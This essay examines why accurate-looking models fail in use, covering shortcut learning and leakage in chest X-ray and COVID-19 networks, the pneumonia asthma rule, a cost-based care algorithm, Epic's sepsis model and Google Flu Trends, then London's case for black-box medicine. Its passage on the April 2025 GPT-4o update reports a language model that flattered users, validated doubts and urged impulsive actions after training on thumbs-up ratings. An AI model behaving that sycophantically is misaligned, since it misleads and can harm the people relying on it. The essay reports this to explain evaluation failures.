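In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

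A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on new images from the two sources combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also scored lower on each training source separately, with 0.733 on NIH images and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images, which would be odd if its predictions were based on the lungs.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. Within either hospital, the rule can't distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it, because it ranks them all the same. In the combined test set, about 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. The AUC of a yes-or-no rule like this one is the average of those two shares, or roughly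 0.86.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right were strong clues, but most individual regions of an NIH image were also enough to identify its source, perhaps because the hospitals processed or compressed images differently.

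To test whether this caused the drop, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUC on the two home hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
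| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of the diagnosis, the network's test score rose and its performance elsewhere fell. This experiment is stronger evidence than the original drop in performance, because Indiana differed from the other sources in many ways and had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to measure performance there precisely.

Training at one hospital does not remove the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network told the two departments' images apart without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

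During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained networks on X-rays of infected patients from one collection and uninfected patients from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also separated infected patients from uninfected ones. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this setup with 408 positive images from a public collection, drawn partly from figures in scientific papers, and more than 100,000 negative images from the NIH. The networks did well on held-out images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

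DeGrave and colleagues checked two other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, so the network's size was not the cause. The gap also persisted when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

Then they edited the images. They swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative patient and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive one. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. In a negative X-ray, moving the patient's own shoulders up to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in the positive collection, multiplied the odds by about 700.

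The lungs did have some influence on the predictions. When the researchers trained a separate network to make negative images look positive, it clouded the lungs as COVID-19 does, though it also added markers and altered the borders. Two of the researchers later told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that they had audited hundreds of such models. They said that changing the network's design had made little difference, while better data had made a large one.

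Developers who know about a shortcut can train a model not to rely on it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) addressed one such shortcut, the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front), by penalising the pneumonia model whenever its output revealed the direction. The resulting model did better at outside hospitals than an ordinary one, but the method requires someone to identify the shortcut in advance.

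### Inputs that contain the answer

Practitioners call it leakage when a model uses inputs that exist only because a person already knew or suspected the answer. The model is then partly repeating that person's judgement, which will not be available if the model is supposed to make its prediction first.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they considered cancerous. They may have known things the photograph does not show, such as how fast the lesion had grown, in which case the most accurate possible model for that test set has to use the ink. But in a clinic where the model is meant to help the doctor decide, the lesion has not been marked yet, so the model has no ink to use.

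Zech and colleagues point to another example in the NIH's images. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a chest drain, because a doctor has already found the collapse and begun treating it. Suppose 80 of 100 collapsed lungs in a test set have a drain. A network that detects only drains would find 80% of the cases but miss the 20 that still need a diagnosis. Scoring patients without drains separately would show this.

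Leakage is harder to spot in a table of numbers. In a set of pneumonia records from the 1990s, most patients had a value of zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. No living patient has a level of zero. The zeros meant that nobody had ordered the test or that staff assumed the result was normal. A model trained on the records treated zero as a sign of low risk, so it was probably using the doctor's impression that the patient looked well.

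The timing of a test can also carry information. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts sudden kidney injury from the records of 703,782 American veterans. Hospitals usually measure creatinine, the substance used to diagnose the injury, in a morning round of tests, but take extra samples from patients the staff are worried about. A sample taken at an unusual hour may therefore indicate risk before anyone reads the result, but this pattern no longer holds if the hospital changes its rounds.

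A practitioner can look for leakage by checking when staff record each input and whether it would exist yet when the model has to produce its output. This requires knowledge of how the hospital works but no access to the model's internal steps.

Splitting the data by patient prevents a cruder form of leakage. The NIH's 112,120 X-rays came from 30,805 patients, more than three each on average. If one patient's images were in both the training and test sets, a network could score well by recognising the patient. Zech and colleagues kept each patient's NIH images on the same side of the split.

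### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project in the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the models predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. On one set of patients, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

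The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

Suppose 6% of patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts a 6% risk for them is correct on both the training and test data, because all of those patients received intensive care. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, the death rate among patients with asthma rises from 6% to 20%. The model learned the risk under the old policy, so the hospital can't rely on its predictions when choosing a new policy. David Cox made this objection to purely predictive models when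 he asked what would happen if doctors used fewer X-rays.

Repairing the model could even lower its test score, since the test patients with asthma did in fact do well.

The project's researchers knew several ways to correct the neural network for asthma, such as leaving out that input or retraining without asthma patients. They still decided not to use the network, because they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially careful treatment and so looked safe to send home. They used logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but a person could find the weight for asthma and change it.

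Nine points of AUC was a lot to give up, and nobody ever measured whether the network would have harmed patients. Later work supports the researchers' suspicion, though. Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 14,199 patients from the same project and found that a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk, probably because these patients got care sooner or got more of it. The rule-based method had produced no rule about chest pain. In a 2017 AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said he believed the old network had learned that pattern too.

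The additive model's results also suggest that hospitals could have used a model they could read without giving up so much accuracy. On these 14,199 patients, its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest.

The asthma pattern is a fault only in some uses. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana notes that the unrepaired model is right for a health insurer. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should count patients with asthma as low risk, because their risk is low under that care.

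### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used. The algorithm predicted each patient's future healthcare costs, and the health system they studied used that prediction as a measure of need. Patients in the top 3% qualified automatically, and those from the 55th to the 96th percentile could join depending on their doctor's view.

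Sicker people tend to have higher medical costs, so cost is a plausible stand-in for need. Cost also appears in every billing record, whereas need has no single measure. At any given score, Black and white patients went on to have similar costs, so the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But Black patients received less care than white patients with the same illnesses, so their costs were lower. Black patients with $5,000 of costs were therefore sicker, on average, than white patients with the same costs.

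At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, and the researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5% without the bias.

Unlike most errors, an error in the target does not shrink as the model improves. A model that predicted every patient's costs perfectly would still rank a sick person with poor access to care below a healthier person who sees doctors often. A test cannot reveal the error if its "correct answers" are also costs. The kidney model of Pollack and colleagues had a similar weakness because its correct answers were past decisions.

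Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with a second outcome, patients' actual illnesses. Outside researchers rarely get data like theirs, which included the algorithm's predictions, its inputs and the quantity it was trained to predict. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the result on more than 3.5 million patients nationwide. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined costs with the number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

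### Many models with the same score

In the ruler example, the wrong model scored higher on the test. Suppose instead that the lesion model also scored 90%. The test could not then separate the two models, and chance differences in training would determine which one the hospital got. This is underspecification, and D'Amour and colleagues argue that it is a separate problem from shortcuts that raise the score. A shortcut that raises the score should produce the same fault in every well-trained model, whereas underspecification allows models from an identical training procedure to have different faults.

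They begin with a simple model of an epidemic in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, cases grow at the rate

$$\beta-\frac1D,$$

and the case counts reveal nothing else about the two numbers. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 5 grows at 0.1 a day, and so does one with β = 0.15 and D = 20. Both fit the first weeks equally well. Solving the equations for the peak, however, gives about 6% of the population infected at once in the first case and 30% in the second. More data from the same weeks would not settle which is right, but a separate study of how long patients stay infectious would.

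Training a neural network starts by setting its millions of adjustable numbers to random values, which depend on an arbitrary number called the seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the seed. All scored close to 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary test barely predicted how well it handled damaged images.

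The same thing happened with ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. They performed about equally on images from familiar types of camera but varied more on a type absent from training. Only 287 test images came from that type, but the researchers calculated that the small number was unlikely to explain the variation. Similarly, 100 copies of a language model called BERT judged how similar two sentences were with almost equal accuracy, but some relied heavily on stereotypes about which jobs women do and others much less. A model could therefore score well without relying heavily on the stereotypes.

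Simple models can have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, mostly using data on British people. Many variants are nearly always inherited together, so the researchers could swap one for another with little effect on accuracy in British test subjects, an example of what Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. But the models' accuracy in people of other backgrounds varied widely, and was only weakly related to their accuracy in British subjects (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.135). A person can read every weight in such a model without learning which of two linked variants affects the eye.

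Practitioners can detect underspecification by training several copies of a model and testing them on unusual cases. They don't always need the correct answers, because they can check how often the copies disagree. Pairs of the ImageNet classifiers disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images and on 51% of images showing everyday objects in unfamiliar positions and settings. A hospital could run five copies of a model on its own unlabelled scans and treat frequent disagreement as a warning. Agreement would be less informative, since all five copies could have learned to rely on the ruler.

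### Whether newer models still learn shortcuts

Most of these experiments used networks that are small by the standards of 2026, but the causes don't depend on size. Training for accuracy rewards any pattern that predicts the answer, and a more capable network may detect fainter patterns.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger classifier that was first trained on 300 million images. It was much more accurate on damaged images. When contrast was sharply reduced, it classified 46% of images correctly, compared with 9% for the smaller network. But its 30 copies still differed far more on damaged images than on the ordinary test. Greater scale improved average performance but did not determine how any particular copy would behave.

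*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, published in 2025, names shortcut learning as a major reason early COVID-19 models were unfit for clinical use. Citing earlier studies, it adds that the problem is not confined to one disease or type of network and that more data does not necessarily help. It offers software that checks X-ray collections for such problems before anyone trains a model. The paper is evidence that developers still have to guard against shortcuts, but it doesn't measure how often the latest models use them.

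Better data can remove particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each respond to a single irrelevant property of an image, such as sharpness. If one of these networks can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the data contain that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a popular COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method can detect only the shortcuts that someone has built a network to find.

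### What a test at another site would catch

Data from another site can expose a fault only if the pattern the model relies on is different there and the correct answers record what users care about.

Source tags, metal tokens and makes of scanner usually meet both conditions, which is why the pneumonia network's AUC fell in Indiana. Zech and colleagues recommend testing on data from a variety of hospitals, because a single extra site may share a practice with the first. A drop in performance still needs investigation, because the new site may simply have harder cases or define the disease differently. At Mount Sinai, the software that labelled the X-rays counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used.

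Chest drains and the asthma pattern fail the first condition. Doctors everywhere drain collapsed lungs, and any hospital that gives patients with asthma intensive care will have records that make them look low-risk. DeGrave and colleagues found that part of their COVID-19 models' remaining performance in Spain could also come from patterns present at both sites. The positive and negative collections in Spain also differed in patient positioning, and networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at both sites. If more men than women have the disease, a model can gain accuracy by recognising men. A doctor already knows the patient's sex and would count it twice by combining it with the model's output.

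Geirhos and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. By that definition, a pattern that has predicted well at every hospital tested so far would not yet count as a shortcut, even if it has nothing to do with the lungs. Practitioners who rely on external tests in effect use this definition.

The cost algorithm fails the second condition. Its manufacturer could have tested it on cost data from every state and found nothing wrong. Examining the model's internal steps would not have helped much either, because the model worked as designed. Its designers had chosen the wrong target, which a buyer could identify from the documentation.

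In practice, people could discover the asthma pattern only by reading the model or by waiting until patients were harmed. Reading a model exposes an error only if the reader knows enough to recognize it. Any doctor would question a rule that asthma protects people from pneumonia, but few would notice if the model gave slightly too little weight to one blood test among 46 inputs.

Inspecting a model can also reveal unexpected problems. When Caruana and colleagues plotted the effect of heart rate, the curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. They checked the records and found no patient with a heart rate in that range. Staff had apparently entered zero for every normal reading, and 91% of patients had a zero. A hospital that connected the model to a bedside monitor would have fed it ordinary values, such as 75, that were absent from its training data. Testing could not have revealed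 this, because the test set also recorded normal heart rates as zero.

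## Failures that approved models showed in use

In most well-documented failures of approved models, users or outside researchers noticed something wrong before the owner had found the cause. A better-chosen test would usually have exposed the fault without anyone studying the model's internal steps. But someone who knew what went into the model, such as its inputs or training signals, would often have known which test to run.

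### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. More than half of US hospitals use medical-records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that rates each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC (the ranking measure used for the pneumonia networks) of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

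In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospitals. The AUC was 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of sepsis cases. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had been slow to treat with antibiotics, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

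Singh explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis patients by their billing codes, although billing practices differ between hospitals. It had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh thought Epic had measured something of little use to a hospital, not that it had miscalculated.

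Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the timing problem by scoring the model three times on 77,582 stays at the same health system, counting fewer of its predictions each time. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors already suspected sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases flagged |
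|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before any sign that doctors suspected it | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The model, which hundreds of hospitals had bought, used antibiotics as an input. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that they suspected some of its data encoded doctors' own suspicions, which would be the same leakage problem.

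Leakage probably doesn't account for the whole drop in the Epic model's AUC, because any model has less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15 in the same comparison, so perhaps 0.06 of that reflects its reliance on what doctors had done. The estimate comes from a single medical centre.

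Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, so a doctor could have read it much like a scorecard if Epic had not kept it secret. The list of inputs alone would have been enough to make her question whether the model detected sepsis or the treatment for it, because the list included antibiotics. But she could not have learned from the list that the model missed two thirds of cases. To find that out, a hospital had to test the model on its own patients, which requires no knowledge of the inputs.

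Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, using boosted decision trees that it can adjust to each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. When they counted only predictions made before doctors first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the range was 0.80 to 0.90. The new version is harder to interpret than the first but did much better where the first had failed. Epic had addressed several criticisms of the old method at the same time, so the switch to trees may explain little of the improvement.

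The new figures warrant some caution. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and the model's own alerts could have prompted those orders. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, so a large effect is unlikely. Most alerts are still false, and staff must evaluate 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. In August 2025, four years after Singh's team published, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

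### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) report each week what share of doctor visits are for flu-like illness, but the figures arrive one to two weeks late. In 2008 Google began estimating them without the delay. *Social media* describes how Google compared 50 million common search queries with past CDC figures, kept the 45 that matched best and combined them in a linear model. Early reports put the model's agreement with the CDC figures at 97%.

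Google had only 1,152 data points to match those 50 million queries against, and a query could match simply because people typed it in winter. The developers had to remove searches about high-school basketball by hand. In spring 2009 a new strain of flu, H1N1, arrived out of season, and the model missed the first wave. That September, Google updated the model with data from the start of the pandemic. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), by a team from Google and the CDC, evaluated both versions.

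The updated model then erred in the other direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. At one point in the 2012–13 flu season they were more than double the CDC's figures, and *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* notes that they put the peak three weeks late. The problem became widely known only when the press reported it in February 2013, about a year and a half after the overestimates began. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, then checked the model against a decade of public health records. Google recalibrated the model once more and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

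Simple monitoring would have caught this early, because the correct figure arrived a week or two after every estimate. If errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low, the chance of ten weekly overestimates in a row would be one in 1,024. Google's errors tended to carry over from one week to the next, so a careful analyst would have waited for a longer run, but not for 18 months. Comparing the model with a crude alternative would also have exposed the problem. Projecting the CDC's old figures forward gave an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google's model. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches did contain useful information.

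Google's engineers could read their entire linear model, but it still failed. The formula doesn't explain why people search for flu, and experts disagree about what changed. Some think news coverage led healthy people to search for flu, while others point to changes Google made to its search page. In 2011 Google began suggesting related searches, and by early 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed "fever" or "cough". Either change could increase flu searches without an increase in flu. The search page changes seem the better explanation because news coverage can't easily account for two years of overestimates, but Google never published the model's 45 queries, so outsiders couldn't settle the matter. Someone who knew both the queries and the planned changes to the search page might have predicted the failure.

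### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it launched the update. The update did well on most offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they complained about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because the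 test results were favourable, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. One change in the update rewarded the model during training for answers that had earned a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI was therefore testing the model partly against the same kind of signal it had just used to train it. For much the same reason, cost data had failed to reveal that the healthcare algorithm was predicting cost instead of illness.

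OpenAI quickly noticed the fault as it monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend. It changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The fault lasted a few days, compared with years for the sepsis model, because millions of people were using OpenAI's model and the company was checking for complaints.

An understanding of the mechanism could have prevented the launch, and it would not have required examining the network's internal parts. It would have been enough to ask what a thumbs-up rewards and then test for that. OpenAI already had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch process did not include a test for sycophancy. It has since added one, and has promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good. That promise gives more weight to testers'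 judgement, which can be valuable, but a tester can sense that something is off without knowing how the model works.

### Faults in the software around Claude

Anthropic's Claude models got worse for some users in August 2025, although the company had not changed the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to the software and hardware that run the models.

From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August made the error far more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. A second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

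The third fault was in the step that chooses the next word. The model gives every candidate a probability, and the software picks from the most likely ones. Some parts of the calculation used less precise numbers than others, so they could rank different candidates as the most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the best one from the list. Engineers had used a workaround since December 2024. In late August they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug in a fast approximate method of finding the top candidates. This bug appeared only under certain conditions, and its behavior could change when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

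Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August and began to deploy a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error first appeared. The fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platforms until 16 September. The company's evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations.

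A fault that affects few requests is also hard to detect from an average score. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted and those requests fail ten percentage points more often than usual, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.08 points. By Hoeffding's inequality, a test needs about 2.9 million requests to reduce its margin of error to that size. Testing the affected servers separately would take fewer than 200 requests. Anthropic has said that it will run evaluations continuously on the live systems and has developed more sensitive ones.

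To repair these faults, the engineers had to understand how the software around the neural network worked. Even complete knowledge of what the network computes would not have revealed that a request was going to the wrong server.

The same company, Anthropic, had a similar episode in spring 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's programming tool, Claude Code, and related products. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how long the model reasons by default, because tests showed only slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users disliked the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, it shipped a change meant to delete old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for an hour. A bug made the software keep deleting reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug took 15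 days to fix. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, multiple kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff.

The third change, on 16 April, added an instruction for the model to keep its messages short. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. When engineers investigated complaints, they removed lines from the instructions one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a drop of 3%. They withdrew the instruction after four days. Better testing would have stopped this change before release, while the forgetting bug could be found by reading the code carefully. Anthropic later gave the faulty change and the rest of the relevant code to Claude Opus 4.7, which found the bug, although the older Opus 4.6 did not.

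### A habit that OpenAI traced to its training

A harmless quirk in ChatGPT is the best evidence that knowing causes can help. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that no evaluation had flagged the increase. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include the word in the check that followed.

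The habit of mentioning goblins grew in later versions, and OpenAI found it concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. When OpenAI compared training outputs for the same tasks, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit had spread to other personalities, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's own outputs as training examples.

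Monitoring revealed the models' habit of mentioning goblins, but OpenAI learned how to remove it only by auditing the training signals. It then withdrew the reward that encouraged the habit and filtered the training data. Without knowing the cause, OpenAI could have done little more than instruct each new model not to mention goblins. It had to do this for GPT-5.5 in its programming tool because that model's training had begun before anyone knew the cause. The audit did not show which internal parts of the network produced the habit, but OpenAI evidently did not need to know this to fix it.

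### Why such cases give no failure rate

Famous failures are a biased sample because they leave out every model that worked, so reviewing them can't show how often black boxes or other models fail. Suppose organisations run 1,000 black boxes, of which 20 fail publicly, and 100 interpretable models, of which five fail publicly. The press would report four times as many black-box failures, even though the interpretable models failed at two and a half times the rate.

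Faults that nobody noticed are missing too. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the accounts of their own failures and could decide what to publish, though both included unflattering details. OpenAI called its explanation of the sycophancy an early assessment. Every missed test also looks obvious in hindsight. Before April 2025, sycophancy was one of many possible faults OpenAI might have built a launch test for, and no company can test for all of them.

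These cases show that a model with a high accuracy score can still give poor results in use, and that a readable model can fail badly. They can't show whether models approved under one standard fail less often than those approved under the other. That comparison would require a register of all the models approved under each standard, with the same follow-up for every one.

### London's argument from medicine

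The ethicist Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), argued that validated accuracy should usually be enough. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote his main claims in order to answer them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. London thinks they were right to prescribe these drugs, because what justifies a treatment is evidence that it helps patients. Patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor can explain it. A less accurate model puts patients at risk, so anyone who favours one for its simplicity has to show that some other benefit makes up for the risk. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless such a benefit is shown.

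Hatherley and colleagues report some support for the view that accuracy can matter more than explanation in medicine. The cardiologist Eric Topol has pointed out that electroconvulsive therapy works well against severe depression, although nobody knows how. In a study of citizens' juries, participants were less inclined to prioritize explanation over accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

The sepsis model's failure does not refute London's argument. By London's own standard, hospitals had little reason to rely on the model, because it had never passed anything like a drug trial. Such a trial compares outcomes for patients who get a treatment with outcomes for similar patients who don't. Epic had instead measured how well the model's scores matched a questionable record of who had sepsis. Kamran and colleagues mention that other researchers studied what doctors did with the model and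 found that patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner.

GPT-4o is a harder case for London, because the update passed an A/B test, the closest thing the software industry has to a clinical trial. The problem was the outcome the test measured, since a company could run a flawless trial of whether users like a model and learn little about whether it is good for them. London can answer that the trial should have measured the right outcome. A painkiller trial can at least start by measuring pain, but nobody can list in advance all the outcomes to measure for a general-purpose chatbot.

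London's comparison also depends on the premise that a model that works in one place will keep working in others, as a drug mostly does. The cases cast more doubt on this premise. Aspirin contains the same compound in every hospital and acts on bodies that are largely alike, but the inputs to a sepsis model partly record how staff behave, which differs between hospitals. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems. The second version did better everywhere, but the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

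Published figures somewhat exaggerate the instability. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version, but the 0.47 matches what Kamran and colleagues got when they excluded predictions made after doctors suspected sepsis. Some of the spread therefore comes from which predictions researchers include and how they score them. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, Wong and colleagues got an AUC of 0.90 when they scored each hospital visit once, and 0.76 when they scored every prediction against the rest of the stay. The meta-analysis of Epic's tools attributed 99.7% of the variation between its results for the first version to real differences rather than chance, but in samples totalling more than 900,000, even small differences count as real.

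Models also change after approval in ways that drugs don't. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. A drug company that changed its formula that often would have to produce new evidence each time. Faults at Anthropic in August 2025 altered the answers even though the model stayed the same, which is more like a drug being contaminated at the factory.

The effects of drugs can also change, and medicine has ways to manage this. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, so laboratories keep testing which ones still work. Doctors who prescribe lithium, London's own example, regularly measure its level in the blood because the useful dose is close to the poisonous one. Nobody fully understands how lithium works, but this monitoring lets doctors use it safely. Much of London's argument would still hold for models if hospitals tested them at each site before use and again after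 each change. His argument supports relying on current, local evidence, but not on a supplier's score from three other sites.

Understanding how a model works would still help people in such a system tell when the evidence for it has expired. A hospital that knows its model counts antibiotic orders will test it again after changing its prescribing rules, while one that doesn't know this will have to test on a fixed schedule and could miss important changes between tests.

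### The reply that accuracy is not the same as benefit

Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque models could greatly benefit patients. But they object to giving accuracy automatic priority, because a model helps a patient only if somebody uses its output well.

In interviews, some pathologists said that a system for marking suspicious areas on a slide need not be very accurate, since the pathologist would look at those areas anyway. People tend to reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make even a small mistake, especially when they can't see how it works. If doctors ignore an accurate black box, its accuracy is wasted, so a designer has a reason to offer a model doctors will use, even if their reluctance is only prejudice.

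A small calculation shows what this argument requires. Suppose a black box detects 80 of every 100 cases of a disease and doctors act on 60% of its correct alerts. They treat 48 patients because of it. An interpretable model detects only 70, but doctors act on 75% of its correct alerts and treat 52 or 53. In general, if s is the share of cases a model detects and u is the share of correct alerts that doctors act on, the interpretable model helps more patients when

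$$\frac{u_{\text{interpretable}}}{u_{\text{black box}}}>\frac{s_{\text{black box}}}{s_{\text{interpretable}}}.$$

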